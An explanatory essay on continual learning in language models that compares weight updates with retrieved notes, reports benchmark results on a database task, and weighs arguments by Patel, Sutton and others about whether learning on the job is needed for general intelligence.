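# Continual learning and persistent memory in AI: a step towards general intelligence, or only retrieval?

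## How an AI system can carry experience forward

Continual learning is a system's ability to improve through a sequence of experiences while keeping the abilities it already had. Most AI systems in wide use today run on large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of it. These models do not learn continually by default, because conversations do not change them. Engineers address this by saving records of what happened and giving them to the unchanged model later, or by changing the model itself. Researchers disagree about whether saving records counts as learning, whether it works as well as changing the model, and whether artificial general intelligence (roughly, a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities) requires either method.

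### Weights, context and notes

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which determine how it processes input. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model often used in research, has about nine billion. During training, an algorithm compares the model's predictions with the text that actually followed, or in later stages scores its answers, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have given a better result. Once the developer puts a copy into service, the model is called frozen because it uses its weights to produce answers but doesn't change them. Developers do train new versions, but on their own schedule and from data they choose, so a correction a user makes one day will not have changed the weights by the next.

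There are practical reasons for this. One set of weights serves many users, so a change made for one user would alter the answers all the others get. Training on new material can also damage older abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The research tradition leaned this way too. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Continual Learning in Transition* that classical work on continual learning mostly assumed that a system acquires its capabilities in training, before deployment, and stores them in its weights.

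The context does change from one answer to the next. It is the text or other input that the model has when it answers, such as instructions, the conversation so far, documents or the output of a database query. The context window, measured in tokens (word fragments), limits its length. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Agentic Memory*, describe windows growing from 128,000 tokens to a million. A frozen model can do better at a task by using examples or information in its context, which is called in-context learning. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) writes the model's behaviour as π_θ(· | q, C), the probabilities of its possible responses to a task q, given weights θ and a context C that holds earlier attempts and their scores. As C grows, the behaviour changes while θ stays fixed.

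A new session begins with none of the old conversation in its context. The same weights meet a blank page, and whatever the model picked up in the last session has gone unless something outside the model kept it. That something is the harness, the software around the model that assembles its context and carries out its actions. The harness can save notes, a term that here covers anything kept outside the weights for later use, whether transcripts, summaries, rules or code. Later it selects some of them and places them in the context, which is retrieval. Jiang and colleagues put this in a formula whose gist is

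output ~ f_θ(current input ⊕ retrieved notes)

where ⊕ stands for joining the two, typically by pasting one after the other. The notes act only through that second term. A note that the harness never retrieves has no effect on anything.

### A formula for the learner

Both ways of carrying experience forward fit into one line:

(θ, s) → U(θ, s, e)

Here θ is the weights, s the saved notes, e the new experience, and U the procedure that updates the pair (θ, s). The version in *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of language-model agents on professional work, adds a subscript for each round of learning. The experience e can include records of actions and their results, and any feedback or reward.

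With a frozen model, U returns (θ, s′), so the notes change but the weights don't. A pure weight update returns (θ′, s), and a system that changes both returns (θ′, s′). If U returns (θ, s), nothing carries over from one task to the next. Researchers use this last case as a stateless baseline for measuring the others.

The formula is a way of classifying changes, and some cases have to be assigned by convention. Many weight updates leave the original weights unchanged and train an adapter, a small added set of weights. An adapter counts here as part of θ because it is used in processing every input. *Continual Learning Exam* places a small component that only chooses which notes to retrieve under s, even though the component is trained. Extra computation on a single question belongs to neither. A system may draft ten answers and pick the best, but Hou and colleagues stress that nothing has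 persisted if the system is unchanged afterwards.

### One lesson, three routes

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) includes a task that shows the difference well. An agent (a language model that acts by issuing commands and reading the results) must answer 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of Amazon products and reviews. The column names are cryptic abbreviations. Prices are in whole cents for electronics but in dollars for office products and musical instruments, and this is undocumented. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and it scores higher the fewer it uses.

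Suppose an early question is about the price of headphones. The agent finds 4,999, answers "$4,999", learns that the answer was wrong, and works out that the column is in cents. Ten questions later, it has to compare an electronics price with the price of a guitar. A stateless agent either has to work out the units again or repeats the mistake.

The simplest remedy is to keep the transcript. The harness stores the full record of the headphones question, including dead ends, and puts it into the context before the next question. Nobody has to decide what was important, but the model must process the whole record again at every question, and the record grows until the window is full. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) tried two rules for a full window, either dropping the oldest episodes to make room for new ones or adding no more.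 With the first rule, lessons from early questions are among the first to be lost. Even a lesson still in the window may not help, because how well a model uses a fact in a long context can depend heavily on where the fact appears.

Alternatively, the harness saves a note as text in a file. After the headphones question, a model writes something like "Electronics prices are in cents, divide by 100; other groups are in dollars". When the guitar question arrives, a search finds this note and places it in the context. Writing the note takes an extra run of a model, and each later question takes a search and a few dozen tokens. The weak point is writing a useful note. *Grounding Agent Memory* (Suresh, Mak and colleagues, 2026) describes agents run on this same database task and includes a note one agent wrote about average electronics prices. The agent recorded that one particular calculation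 gives 52.96 where the correct answer is 96.23, and concluded that a different price field or set of rows must be needed, but it did not record how to get the correct answer.

Suresh and colleagues at Microsoft also measured how much both kinds of record help. They used GPT-5.4 with frozen weights, started a fresh session for every question, and averaged the results over five runs of 40 questions. In the last condition, a second agent checked each note against the live database before saving it.

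| Carried over from earlier questions | Correct answers | Queries per question | Input tokens per run | Output tokens per run | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39% | 8.8 | 3.14 million | 93,400 | $3.38 |
| Full transcripts in context | 61% | 3.0 | 5.42 million | 20,500 | $2.01 |
| Retrieved notes | 70% | 5.6 | 2.13 million | 55,900 | $1.99 |
| Retrieved notes, checked | 73% | 4.7 | 1.69 million | 45,400 | $1.68 |

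Agents clearly do better carrying some experience forward than none. Transcripts gave the model the most to read, but the cost still fell, partly because an agent that runs three queries instead of nine writes much less. It is less clear whether notes beat transcripts. The two success rates have margins of error of 16 and 11 percentage points, and the costs exclude the agents that write the notes. Asawa and colleagues also found that plain transcripts outperformed dedicated memory systems across six kinds of task.

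The remaining route changes θ. Fang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Route to Remember*, give a recipe for it, which they tested on facts about users and which would carry over to the cents. A model first extracts the key points of a session and turns each into practice questions. Some ask for the fact in varied wording. Some contain a false premise ("since electronics prices are in dollars...") that the answer has to correct, and some ask about things that the session never covered, where the right response is to decline. Training then uses the same model in two roles. The teacher has the facts in its context; the student, which carries a trainable adapter, does not. The student answers a practice question q with some text y, and training adjusts the adapter so as to shrink

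Σ KL( teacher(next token | q, M, y so far) ‖ student(next token | q, y so far) )

where M is the saved facts, the sum runs over the tokens of y, and KL is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities lie. When it is small, the student answers without the facts nearly as the teacher does with them.

A weight update doesn't have to start from a stated fact. In work by Mirtaheri and colleagues, agents make 16 attempts at a task, and one of the training methods makes the kinds of action found in the better-scoring attempts more likely. An agent that learned the database this way might become more inclined to look at a few sample prices before calculating, even though nobody had written down the word "cents".

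After a weight update, the lesson takes up no room in the context, and the computation needed to answer a query doesn't grow with the length of the history. But the update itself takes a lot of computation. Fang and colleagues estimate that preparing their training data took about 150 million tokens per evaluation, and that each query then needs about 240,000 fewer input tokens than rereading the full history. The update therefore saves tokens overall only after about 600 queries per stored memory. Compared with retrieval, which adds far fewer tokens to each query than rereading does, the break-even point is around 100,000 queries. Both break-even figures count only tokens and omit the computation for the training itself, so the true thresholds are higher. The lesson can also fade. Their adapters answered 59.9% of questions correctly right after the relevant session but only 32.4% eighty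 sessions later, a much steeper decline than with retrieval.

### Deleting and correcting the lesson

Deleting the stored record is the clearest way to tell the routes apart. If someone erases the transcript or the note about cents, and no other record of the lesson survives, the agent will again put the price of headphones at 4,999 dollars. *Where is Physical RSI capability from?* (2026; RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) reports an experiment of this kind, in which a model with fixed weights worked through six rounds of physical tasks whose layout changed each time. In the last three rounds, the agent succeeded in 15 of 36 attempts with its saved history and 3 of 36 without it. With the history but without the grader's feedback, it succeeded in 5 of 36. The numbers are small, but the drop is large and fits what the formula predicts when s is empty and θ has not changed.

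After a weight update, by contrast, the agent will still divide by 100 even if the practice questions and the original note are deleted. Removing the lesson requires either training again or removing the adapter, along with everything else it learned in training. Some methods can overwrite a single fact in the weights, but Fang and colleagues observe that these methods degrade after thousands of edits. No one can open the weights and read what they contain, either. A system with notes can search them and report that it has no entry, whereas Fang and colleagues' adapters sometimes made up specific salaries and body weights when asked for details that no session had contained.

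Lessons should be easy to correct because they can become outdated. Halfway through the questions, Asawa and colleagues alter the database. Electronics get a new column with updated prices, and the old column stays in place. The rule "take the old column and divide by 100" still runs without an error but now returns outdated prices. An engineer or the agent itself can fix a note by rewriting one line, if somebody notices the problem. Suresh and colleagues show an uncorrected note that still directed the agent to a table the change had removed. Correcting an outdated lesson in the weights takes further training, which risks damaging whatever else the model has learned.

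### Three questions under one heading

People arguing about continual learning tend to mix up three questions whose answers do not depend on one another. Someone can deny that notes count as learning and still think they are enough for general intelligence, or accept that they count as learning but think they are far too weak.

Whether notes count as learning depends largely on how we define learning and what we count as the learner. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) argues that reasoning with a frozen model and a temporary context "is not itself continual learning", because it does not persistently update the complete learning system, though it accepts that an agent can retain information in an external memory. *Continual Learning Exam* defines continual learning so that a change to the notes, the weights or both can qualify, as long as the purpose is better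 performance later without loss of useful abilities. People on either side could agree on everything the database agent did and still disagree about whether the learner is the model alone, which did not change, or the model together with its files, which did. When critics compare a note to a memo left for a reader who never improves, they are treating the model alone as the learner.

Whether notes work as well as weight updates has to be measured, and the answer may depend on what the system is learning. A sentence can record the unit of a price, but it may not be able to convey a feel for badly labelled databases. A system may also keep a lesson without using it. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) compares five agents on streams of machine-learning research tasks, with and without saved state. The saved state helped all five reach strong solutions sooner but did not consistently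 improve their final results. The rise from 39% to 70% on the database is evidence that notes are better than no notes, but it does not show whether they work as well as weight updates, because no agent in that comparison updated its weights.

Whether general intelligence needs either route depends partly on how one defines it, and the systems in question do not yet exist. Hou and colleagues see the way there in systems that keep improving after deployment, not only in stronger static models. The opposing view is that a capable enough model could work out what it needs afresh each time from the information in front of it.

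## The case that learning on the job is the missing step

In a popular essay of June 2025, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argued that language models fall short of human workers mainly because they do not improve with practice. Patel had spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to help produce the podcast by tidying up transcripts, choosing clips to post or drafting an essay passage by passage. He rated the models five out of ten at these short tasks, in which both the input and the output are text. A new human editor might also start at five, but becomes very good over time by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked. A user can keep rewriting a model's standing instructions, but in Patel's experience this does not produce comparable improvement: "You're stuck with the abilities you get out of the box."

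### Coaching a model

Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone. A child normally learns by blowing, listening and adjusting. Suppose instead that the teacher sends each student away at the first mistake and writes notes on what went wrong, and the next student has to play Charlie Parker from those notes. No notes would be good enough. Each new student corresponds to a new session with a frozen model. The comparison relies on a physical skill, which text conveys badly, and on students who start from nothing, whereas a language model starts out knowing a great deal. For Patel's argument to hold, most of what makes an employee good has to be more like playing the saxophone than like knowing the rule about prices in cents.

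Models do respond to coaching within a session. When Patel wrote an essay with one, its first few paragraphs were bad, but it began to make good suggestions after he rewrote them. The model lost all of this when the session ended. Summaries preserve some of what a model learned, but Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would often undo an improvement they had worked out together because the summary had left out the reason for it.

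Companies can also change the weights by reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scored attempts. Patel objects that someone has to build a practice environment for every part of a job, which nobody had to do for his editors. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, replying below the essay, suspects that people's learning on the job is much like reinforcement learning, because they notice that something went well or badly and adjust. On this view, models are behind only in degree. They are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt. Greenblatt also thinks that ordinary fine-tuning would probably have solved the podcast problems, and that no company had yet made it easy to use. If so, Patel's hundred hours are evidence more about the products of mid-2025 than about what the models could be taught.

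### The dilemma

Six months later, Patel (2025) used this complaint in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* to challenge people who expect general intelligence within a few years and are also enthusiastic about training models in particular skills. AI companies were paying a chain of suppliers for environments in which models rehearse such skills, for example using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. Patel argued that if models will soon learn on the job by themselves, this training is pointless, because they could pick up Excel when a job called for it, as people do. If they won't, general intelligence is not close.

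At a dinner, a biologist said that her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. But the dots' appearance depends partly on how a particular laboratory prepares its slides, and the next small task will be different. Patel thinks human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training pipeline for each small task.

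Patel accepts that for browsers and other common tools, it is more efficient to teach a skill once, in training, than to have every copy of a model learn it again for every customer. But he says that people underrate how much of a job is specific to one company. Another objection is that the skills drilled in training only have to produce an automated AI researcher, which can then work out how to make models learn. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would discover an algorithm that has eluded people for most of a century.

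That answer is less convincing, because a tool can speed up research into an ability it lacks. In a comment on the essay, a reader defends the scenario *AI 2027* by arguing that models that write nearly all the code and analyse experiments well might compress the remaining 5 to 15 years of work on continual learning into one to three, even if they can't learn continually themselves.

### Pooled learning and the forecasts

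Patel expects enormous effects once models can learn on the job, because copies of a model, unlike people, can combine what they learn. One AI would in effect be learning every job in the world. In the June essay, he wrote that such a system might quite rapidly become a superintelligence, even without further improvements to the algorithms.

The December essay is more cautious about a runaway lead. The first thousand copies working as consultants would each learn a great deal, but the millionth might learn little that the others had not, and competitors would soon reproduce the method. Greenblatt adds that the process could be slow if efficient learning takes a lot of computation. The copies can share what they learn by reading each other's notes, but combining weight updates from thousands of different jobs without damaging older abilities is much harder, and Patel's scenario assumes that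 someone has solved this problem.

He attached dates to most of this:

| Forecast made | What Patel expects | When |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | AI does a small business's taxes from start to finish, as well as a competent manager could in a week | 2028, at even odds |
| June 2025 | AI learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a human | 2032, at even odds |
| December 2025 | Labs release something they call continual learning, and it is real progress | Probably 2026 |
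| December 2025 | Continual learning reaches human level | Perhaps another 5 to 10 years |
| December 2025 | Labs have made significant progress on continual learning and models earn hundreds of billions of dollars, but have not automated all knowledge work | 2030 |
| December 2025 | General intelligence, in the sense of being able to automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs | Within a decade or two |

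Some people who dispute the dates still agree that continual learning is needed. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in August 2025 that continual learning may be easier than it looks, and that Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Douglas and Patel disagree more deeply about what would happen without one. Douglas and a colleague, Trenton Bricken, had told Patel that companies could automate white-collar work within five years by collecting data on each kind of task, even if AI progress stalled. Patel estimated that under 25% of white-collar employment would disappear in that case.

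### A world too large for any fixed model

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed, his former student, go further than Patel and argue that no fixed model can be adequate, because the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator and every approximation needs continual updating. Patel's argument concerns jobs, and would lose its force if someone could list what the jobs require. Sutton and Javed made their argument in 2026 on Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, where Sutton also objected to the term "continual learning" because "All learning is continual."

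They call this the big world hypothesis. In a talk listed in Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023*, Javed said that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent cannot represent the best way of acting even with infinite data. A toy case shows why learning would help. Suppose an agent can hold 10 facts, the world contains 1,000 facts that never change, and each week's work depends on a random 10 of them. If a developer chooses the agent's facts in advance, the agent will hold a fact it needs only about once every ten weeks. An agent that can drop last week's facts and learn this week's could hold all ten.

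Building a bigger agent may not help, because the computers that make bigger agents possible are also part of the world and make it more complex. Lewandowski and colleagues (2025) formalize this argument in *The World Is Bigger!*, where the agent is part of the world it has to predict. They prove that such an agent is always constrained, in that its situation is equivalent to seeing only part of an environment with infinitely many states. They also built an artificial problem to measure how well an agent keeps adapting by learning new predictions. Deep nonlinear networks, the broad family that includes language models, struggled to keep adapting. Sutton considers the related problem of catastrophic forgetting "totally curable".

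The toy case assumes that the thousand facts are unrelated. If a few rules generate them all, an agent that has learned the rules needs no further facts. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts the big world hypothesis with the Platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, which holds that training would converge on the function that generates reality. An agent trained in a simulator built on that function should be able to act in the real world without further learning. Physics may well reduce to a few rules, but this seems less likely for one laboratory's slides or one podcast's audience.

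Even if the big world hypothesis is true, it does not by itself establish Patel's conclusion. It implies that a fixed model will fall short of the best possible behaviour, but a model could fall well short of that and still do every office job adequately. It also does not imply that the weights have to change. An agent with a frozen model still changes as its notes grow, and in the toy case it could look up each week's ten facts.

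In *Richard Sutton*, an interview with Patel (2025), Sutton objected that language models predict what a person would say, not what the world will do, and that they don't adjust when something unexpected happens. Patel replied that they do adjust within the context, for instance when a model abandons a wrong approach halfway through a mathematics problem and starts again. They also disagree about whether a language model is a sensible starting point. Sutton thinks that methods built on human knowledge have always lost in the end to methods that learn from experience. Patel later pointed out, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), that AlphaGo learned from human games of Go and was still superhuman, although AlphaZero, which used no human games, was better. So Sutton may be right about which kind of system wins eventually, but that doesn't settle which kind will reach general intelligence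 first.

### Sutskever and Liang

On Patel's podcast in November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with him that the lack of continual learning is a major bottleneck. Ojha's *Ilya Declares the End of the Scaling Era* describes Sutskever's idea of a superintelligence as a "superintelligent 15-year-old", which starts with a great capacity to learn rather than extensive knowledge. Many such learners working across the economy could pick up thousands of skills and pool them. If general intelligence means being able to learn any job, rather than already being able to do it, then it requires learning by definition.

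A transcript that circulated in China in July 2026, purportedly of a meeting with investors that May, attributes a still bolder view to Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek. The Chinese news site Huxiu (2026), which printed the full text, warned that software had transcribed it, that an AI had organised it without marking who was speaking, and that Huxiu had not checked it against a recording. Li and Wen (2026), in *National Business Daily*, reported that an institutional investor in DeepSeek vouched for both the meeting and the contents. *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026) reports that DeepSeek did not confirm the text. But *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter, who said the company suspended a funding round partly because Liang was frustrated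 by online reports of his comments. That suggests the text is at least partly genuine, but any given sentence may still be inaccurate.

In The Low Down's English version, *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026), Liang describes AI progress as a staircase. Step-by-step reasoning was the stair for 2025, and agents are the stair for 2026. Continual learning comes next, then models that develop their own successors, and finally robots. He says, "Solve continual learning first and general intelligence follows easily," but adds that nobody has yet found a method that really works.

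Parts of the transcript fit Patel's dilemma well. The speaker says that half of DeepSeek's core researchers are labelling data, and calls building general intelligence by hand tiring and poor value for the effort. But he agrees with Patel's critics about automated research. He says that AI that cannot learn continually is already very useful to DeepSeek in developing the next version, and that the company is now quite certain it needs AI's help to reach general intelligence.

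Sutton, Sutskever and Liang agree, which shows that the view is common among people who build these systems. Their agreement is not independent evidence that the view is true, because all three run companies that are looking for the next breakthrough, and the words attributed to Liang were part of a pitch to investors.

### The premises

Patel's version of the argument can be put like this:

1. A system has general intelligence only if it can do nearly all the jobs that knowledge workers do. (Definition)
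2. Nearly all of these jobs depend on skills and context that are specific to one workplace, keep changing, and are impossible to list in advance. (Empirical)
3. Written instructions cannot convey enough of this. A worker has to try things, correct mistakes and retain what worked. (Empirical)
4. Present models do this only within a session. (Empirical)
5. More training of the present kind will not give models the ability to do it across sessions. (Empirical, and a prediction)
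6. Therefore general intelligence has to wait for a new way of learning on the job.

The evidence for the second premise is mostly examples like the macrophage. Researchers could test it more directly by comparing new employees with equally able ones who have been in the job for six months, since the difference between them is roughly what the job teaches. The third premise matters most to the argument and has the least support. The gains from notes in the database experiments show that written text can convey some of what experience teaches, but nobody has measured how much of an ordinary job can be learned that way. The fourth is true of the weights by default, but defenders of notes deny that the weights are the right place to look. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI rejects the fifth and expects that further scaling will produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

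Calling continual learning *the* missing step also assumes that nothing else of similar size is missing, which is an empirical premise. The transcript attributed to Liang comes close to this claim, but Patel expects to say in 2030 that general intelligence also needs several other things, which he cannot yet name. Greenblatt thinks that something other than learning on the job was already the main limit on most useful tasks in 2025.

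### Could training on many skills teach a model to learn?

Both the dilemma and the fifth premise leave out the possibility that training on a wide enough range of practice environments might produce a general ability to cope with unfamiliar work. Something similar happened with GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, which turned out to be capable of in-context learning although its developers had trained it only to predict text. The comment that defends *AI 2027* also suggests this possibility, and describes agents that could be dropped into a new situation and work it out as they go, taking notes. In that case, the drilling in Excel and web browsers would not be pointless even if human-like learners were close, because it would produce them.

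This is enough to show that the dilemma is not a strict choice between two options. Patel had conceded most of the points this objection relies on two months earlier. In his piece on the Sutton interview, he wrote that in-context learning emerged spontaneously from training on long sequences, and that models might learn to be just as flexible over longer periods if information could pass from one context window to the next. His other evidence, that AI companies would not pay for specific skills if they expected models to pick them up on the job, is also weak. A company might buy Excel training because customers want a model that is good at Excel now.

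The fifth premise still holds in a weaker form. A model learns in this way to make good use of its context, but the context is empty again at the next session. Wide training might also make the model better at writing notes for itself, but the argument then depends on whether notes can hold what an editor knows after six months, which is the subject of the third premise. Patel also points out that a model rewarded only for the final outcome gets roughly one bit of information from an attempt that may run to tens of thousands of tokens. Learning how to learn from so little feedback could take a very large number of environments.

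An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would train copies of one model on 10, 100 and 1,000 kinds of environment, using the same total computation for each copy, and then give each copy a long series of sessions in an unfamiliar job with its weights frozen. If the copies with more varied training start with higher scores but improve no faster, the companies are adding skills one at a time, as Patel says. If they also improve faster from session to session, the training is teaching them how to learn.

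## The case that stored notes are not learning

Patel found that notes did not turn a model into a better editor. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, give a general reason to expect this. They think researchers who describe a growing store of notes as an agent's learning are confusing a change in the store with a change in the model, which stays the same. They also argue, with a theorem, that leaving the model unchanged limits what the agent can do.

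They object to judging retrieval, a substitute for learning, as if it were learning. They don't blame developers for relying on notes, which people can inspect, undo and delete, and they call retrieval "the right choice to ship".

### The diary

Xu and colleagues compare most present agents to a person who writes lessons in a diary. That person can use a lesson only by consulting the diary, and will think to do so only when a new situation looks enough like the old one, whereas someone who has absorbed the lesson can use it anywhere. In Reflexion, for example, a 2023 agent design, a model writes criticisms of its failed attempts and reads them before it tries again. Its developers called this "verbal reinforcement learning", but even after thousands of criticisms, every session starts with the original model.

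The agent's weights after t sessions are the same as the weights it began with (θ_t = θ_0). Its assisted performance, or how well it does with its notes, may therefore rise a great deal while its unassisted competence, or how well it does without them, stays where it started. Without their notes, the database agents that Suresh and colleagues tested would drop from 70% back to about 39%, however many questions they had worked through.

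That difference is real, but it can be smaller than the diary suggests. A harness can place a short rule in the context at the start of every session, so the model doesn't have to look it up. The rule that electronics prices are in cents would then always be available and would take up only a few tokens. Choosing the right note becomes a problem only when there are more notes than the context window can hold or the model can use. Changes to the weights are also not always more durable than notes. The adapters that Fang and colleagues trained lost nearly half their accuracy over eighty sessions, whereas a line in a text file stays as it was written.

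### Counting combinations

The theorem is about new combinations of familiar things. Xu and colleagues contrast a lookup table, which holds answers to cases someone has already met, with a function, which gives an answer for any case. Suppose that an agent in a hospital works with k drugs and has to predict the effect of taking any two of them together. The number of pairs is

N = k(k − 1)/2

which is 190 for 20 drugs. The agent has seen n of these pairs and saved the results. Each test question is about a pair drawn at random, with all pairs equally likely.

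With probability n/N, the pair is in the notes, and the proof assumes that the agent finds it and answers correctly. Otherwise the frozen model has to work out the answer from whatever examples it retrieves. Let ā be the highest accuracy it can reach on these unseen pairs, including any step-by-step reasoning it does about the examples. Then

accuracy ≤ n/N + (1 − n/N)ā

If the agent has to reach a target accuracy T, the right-hand side must be at least T. Collecting the terms in n/N gives

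(n/N)(1 − ā) ≥ T − ā

and therefore

n ≥ N(T − ā)/(1 − ā)

With 20 drugs, ā = 0.5 and a target of 90%, the fraction is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, so the agent needs 152 of the 190 pairs in its notes. With 40 drugs it needs 624 of 780. The requirement depends heavily on ā:

| Best accuracy on unseen pairs (ā) | Share of pairs needed for 90% | With 20 drugs | With 40 drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 171 of 190 | 702 of 780 |
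| 0.5 | 80% | 152 of 190 | 624 of 780 |
| 0.8 | 50% | 95 of 190 | 390 of 780 |
| 0.9 or more | none | 0 | 0 |

The other half of the theorem describes a model that trains on the same examples and looks for the rule behind them. By a standard result in learning theory, a suitable learner needs at most about

(d log(1/δ) + log(1/β))/δ

examples, up to a constant factor. Here δ = 1 − T is the error rate that the target allows, β is the chance of failing because the sample was unlucky, and d measures the complexity of the family of rules that the learner is choosing from. If the answers are yes or no, d is the largest number of cases for which the family contains a rule to fit every possible pattern of answers. The number of drugs does not appear in the formula. If d stays the same, going from 20 drugs to 40 roughly quadruples the notes that the first agent needs but adds nothing to the training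 examples that the second one needs.

Xu and colleagues illustrate this with arithmetic. Their rule uses a prime number, say 101, and a secret number c, say 17. It combines two numbers by multiplying them, adding c, and keeping the remainder after dividing by 101. So 6 and 9 give 54 + 17 = 71. A learner that knows the form of the rule but not c can recover c from this one example, since 71 − 54 = 17, and can then combine any pair. For 12 and 20, it gets 240 + 17 = 257, which leaves a remainder of 55. An agent that stores results but cannot work out the rule needs a note for most pairs.

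### What the frozen model can work out

The algebra is correct, but the conclusion holds only if ā stays below the target. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not separate the two systems if the frozen model with its notes already reaches the target, and they say that researchers can measure ā on held-out pairs. They expect ā to be low on material that the training data barely covered, such as an organisation's own legal conventions or clinical protocols written after the model was trained.

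They can prove that ā is low in one case, where the effect of each pair of drugs is unrelated to the effects of the others. Reasoning about known pairs is then useless, and the model can only guess. But training is no better, because there is no rule to find and the learner would also have to memorise every pair. For the theorem to favour training, the rule must be regular enough for a learner to find from a few examples, yet too obscure for a capable frozen model to work out from the same examples.

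The paper's appendix looks for rules of this kind by measuring how much information the retrieved examples contain. If they contain too little to single out the rule, a model can't reliably identify it by reasoning. Even then, a low ā follows only if the candidate rules disagree on enough pairs, a condition the current text adds to correct an earlier version. This approach gives no bound in the arithmetic example, because a single stored result determines c. If the frozen model does badly there, the cause is poor reasoning or poor calculation, and a model that can run a few lines of code calculates well.

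The arithmetic example also favours the learner, which starts with the form of the rule (multiply, add a number, take a remainder). The frozen model could recover c by the same subtraction if a note gave it the same information. It could then save "multiply, add 17, divide by 101, keep the remainder". With that note and a calculator, it would answer nearly every question, so one saved sentence could close the gap in the example where the theoretical gap is largest.

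In the proof, notes are solved cases, but agents also save rules. Xu and colleagues allow for this by defining the model's error to cover everything the frozen system can do with its notes, including inferring a rule. The theorem still holds under this definition, but it is harder to believe that ā stays fixed. They write in one passage that each new episode increases n and does not change ā, and conclude from this that a note-keeping agent's ability to generalise never improves. But they write in another that inducing a rule in context can raise ā substantially. If so, an agent that draws good rules from its experience raises its ā as it works, which moves it down the rows of the table above.

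In real work, some combinations also come up more often than others. The proof treats all pairs as equally likely, so covering 80% of the questions requires covering 80% of the pairs. If 40 common combinations accounted for 80% of a hospital's questions, 40 notes would be enough to reach the same target at ā = 0.5. The theorem is strongest for work in which almost every case is a new combination.

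Some experiments do find that frozen models struggle with new combinations. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 12 open models examples of two simple operations on words, each marked by a symbol. One symbol meant replacing each word with its opposite, so that "dry lie" became "wet stand". Another meant swapping two words. After also seeing a few examples with both symbols, the models had to apply both operations to a new pair of words. Adding more examples of the single operations made most models worse at this combined task. One Llama model with 13 billion parameters lost 7.5% in average accuracy as the number of examples for each operation rose from 2 to 30. The models often performed only one of the two operations, apparently because they matched the question to whichever kind of example was most common.

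This supports the assumption that ā can stay low even when all the needed skills are in the context, though all 12 models are old or small by the standards of late 2026. But Liu and colleagues also improved the results without training the models, by rewriting the single-operation examples as incomplete versions of the two-step task, with the missing step marked. *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026) reports a similar result for agents with saved notes. A deliberately simple retrieval system found the right rules but failed to apply them, and presenting the same rules more clearly closed most of the gap. So a low ā may reflect how the notes are written as much as what the frozen model can do.

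### Whether training finds the rule

The other side of the theorem assumes a learner that finds the right rule whenever the examples are sufficient. Ordinary language model training doesn't guarantee this. Xu and colleagues cite findings that standard fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) mostly changes how a model accesses its knowledge, not the knowledge itself. They argue for more targeted methods, but that means engineers have yet to build the theorem's "appropriate" learner for this purpose.

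Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind compared fine-tuning with in-context learning in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, mostly using the model Gemini 1.5 Flash. One test used one-sentence descriptions of invented celebrities. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on sentences that put the name first, and gave another copy, with its weights frozen, the sentences in its context. Both copies then had to pick the name that matched a description. The fine-tuned copy scored close to zero because it preferred names that had been the right completion during training, while the frozen copy was nearly perfect.

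A second, preliminary experiment comes closer to the theorem. Lampinen and colleagues invented a procedure for transforming mathematical expressions, loosely modelled on differentiation, in which "sin" becomes "meep" and products follow an unfamiliar rule. They gave the model examples of some combinations of expression types, such as an exponential times a polynomial, and tested it on others. With few examples, the frozen model generally did better than the fine-tuned one. With more examples, the frozen model's score hardly changed, while the fine-tuned model's kept rising.

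These results give some support to both sides. Xu and colleagues predict the flat line for a system that only collects examples, and they expect the rising line from training. But the trained model started behind, which the neat recovery of c from one example would not suggest. Neither method did much worse on unseen combinations than on new examples of combinations it had already seen, so new combinations were not the main difficulty in this task. The score measured how closely the text of an answer overlapped with the correct answer, so it cannot be converted into a value of ā.

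Fine-tuning did much better on the celebrity task when Lampinen and colleagues first had a model draw inferences from the material in its context and then added those inferences to the training data. The training worked because a model had already drawn the relevant conclusions by reading, so it is hard to treat fine-tuning and learning from context as strict opposites.

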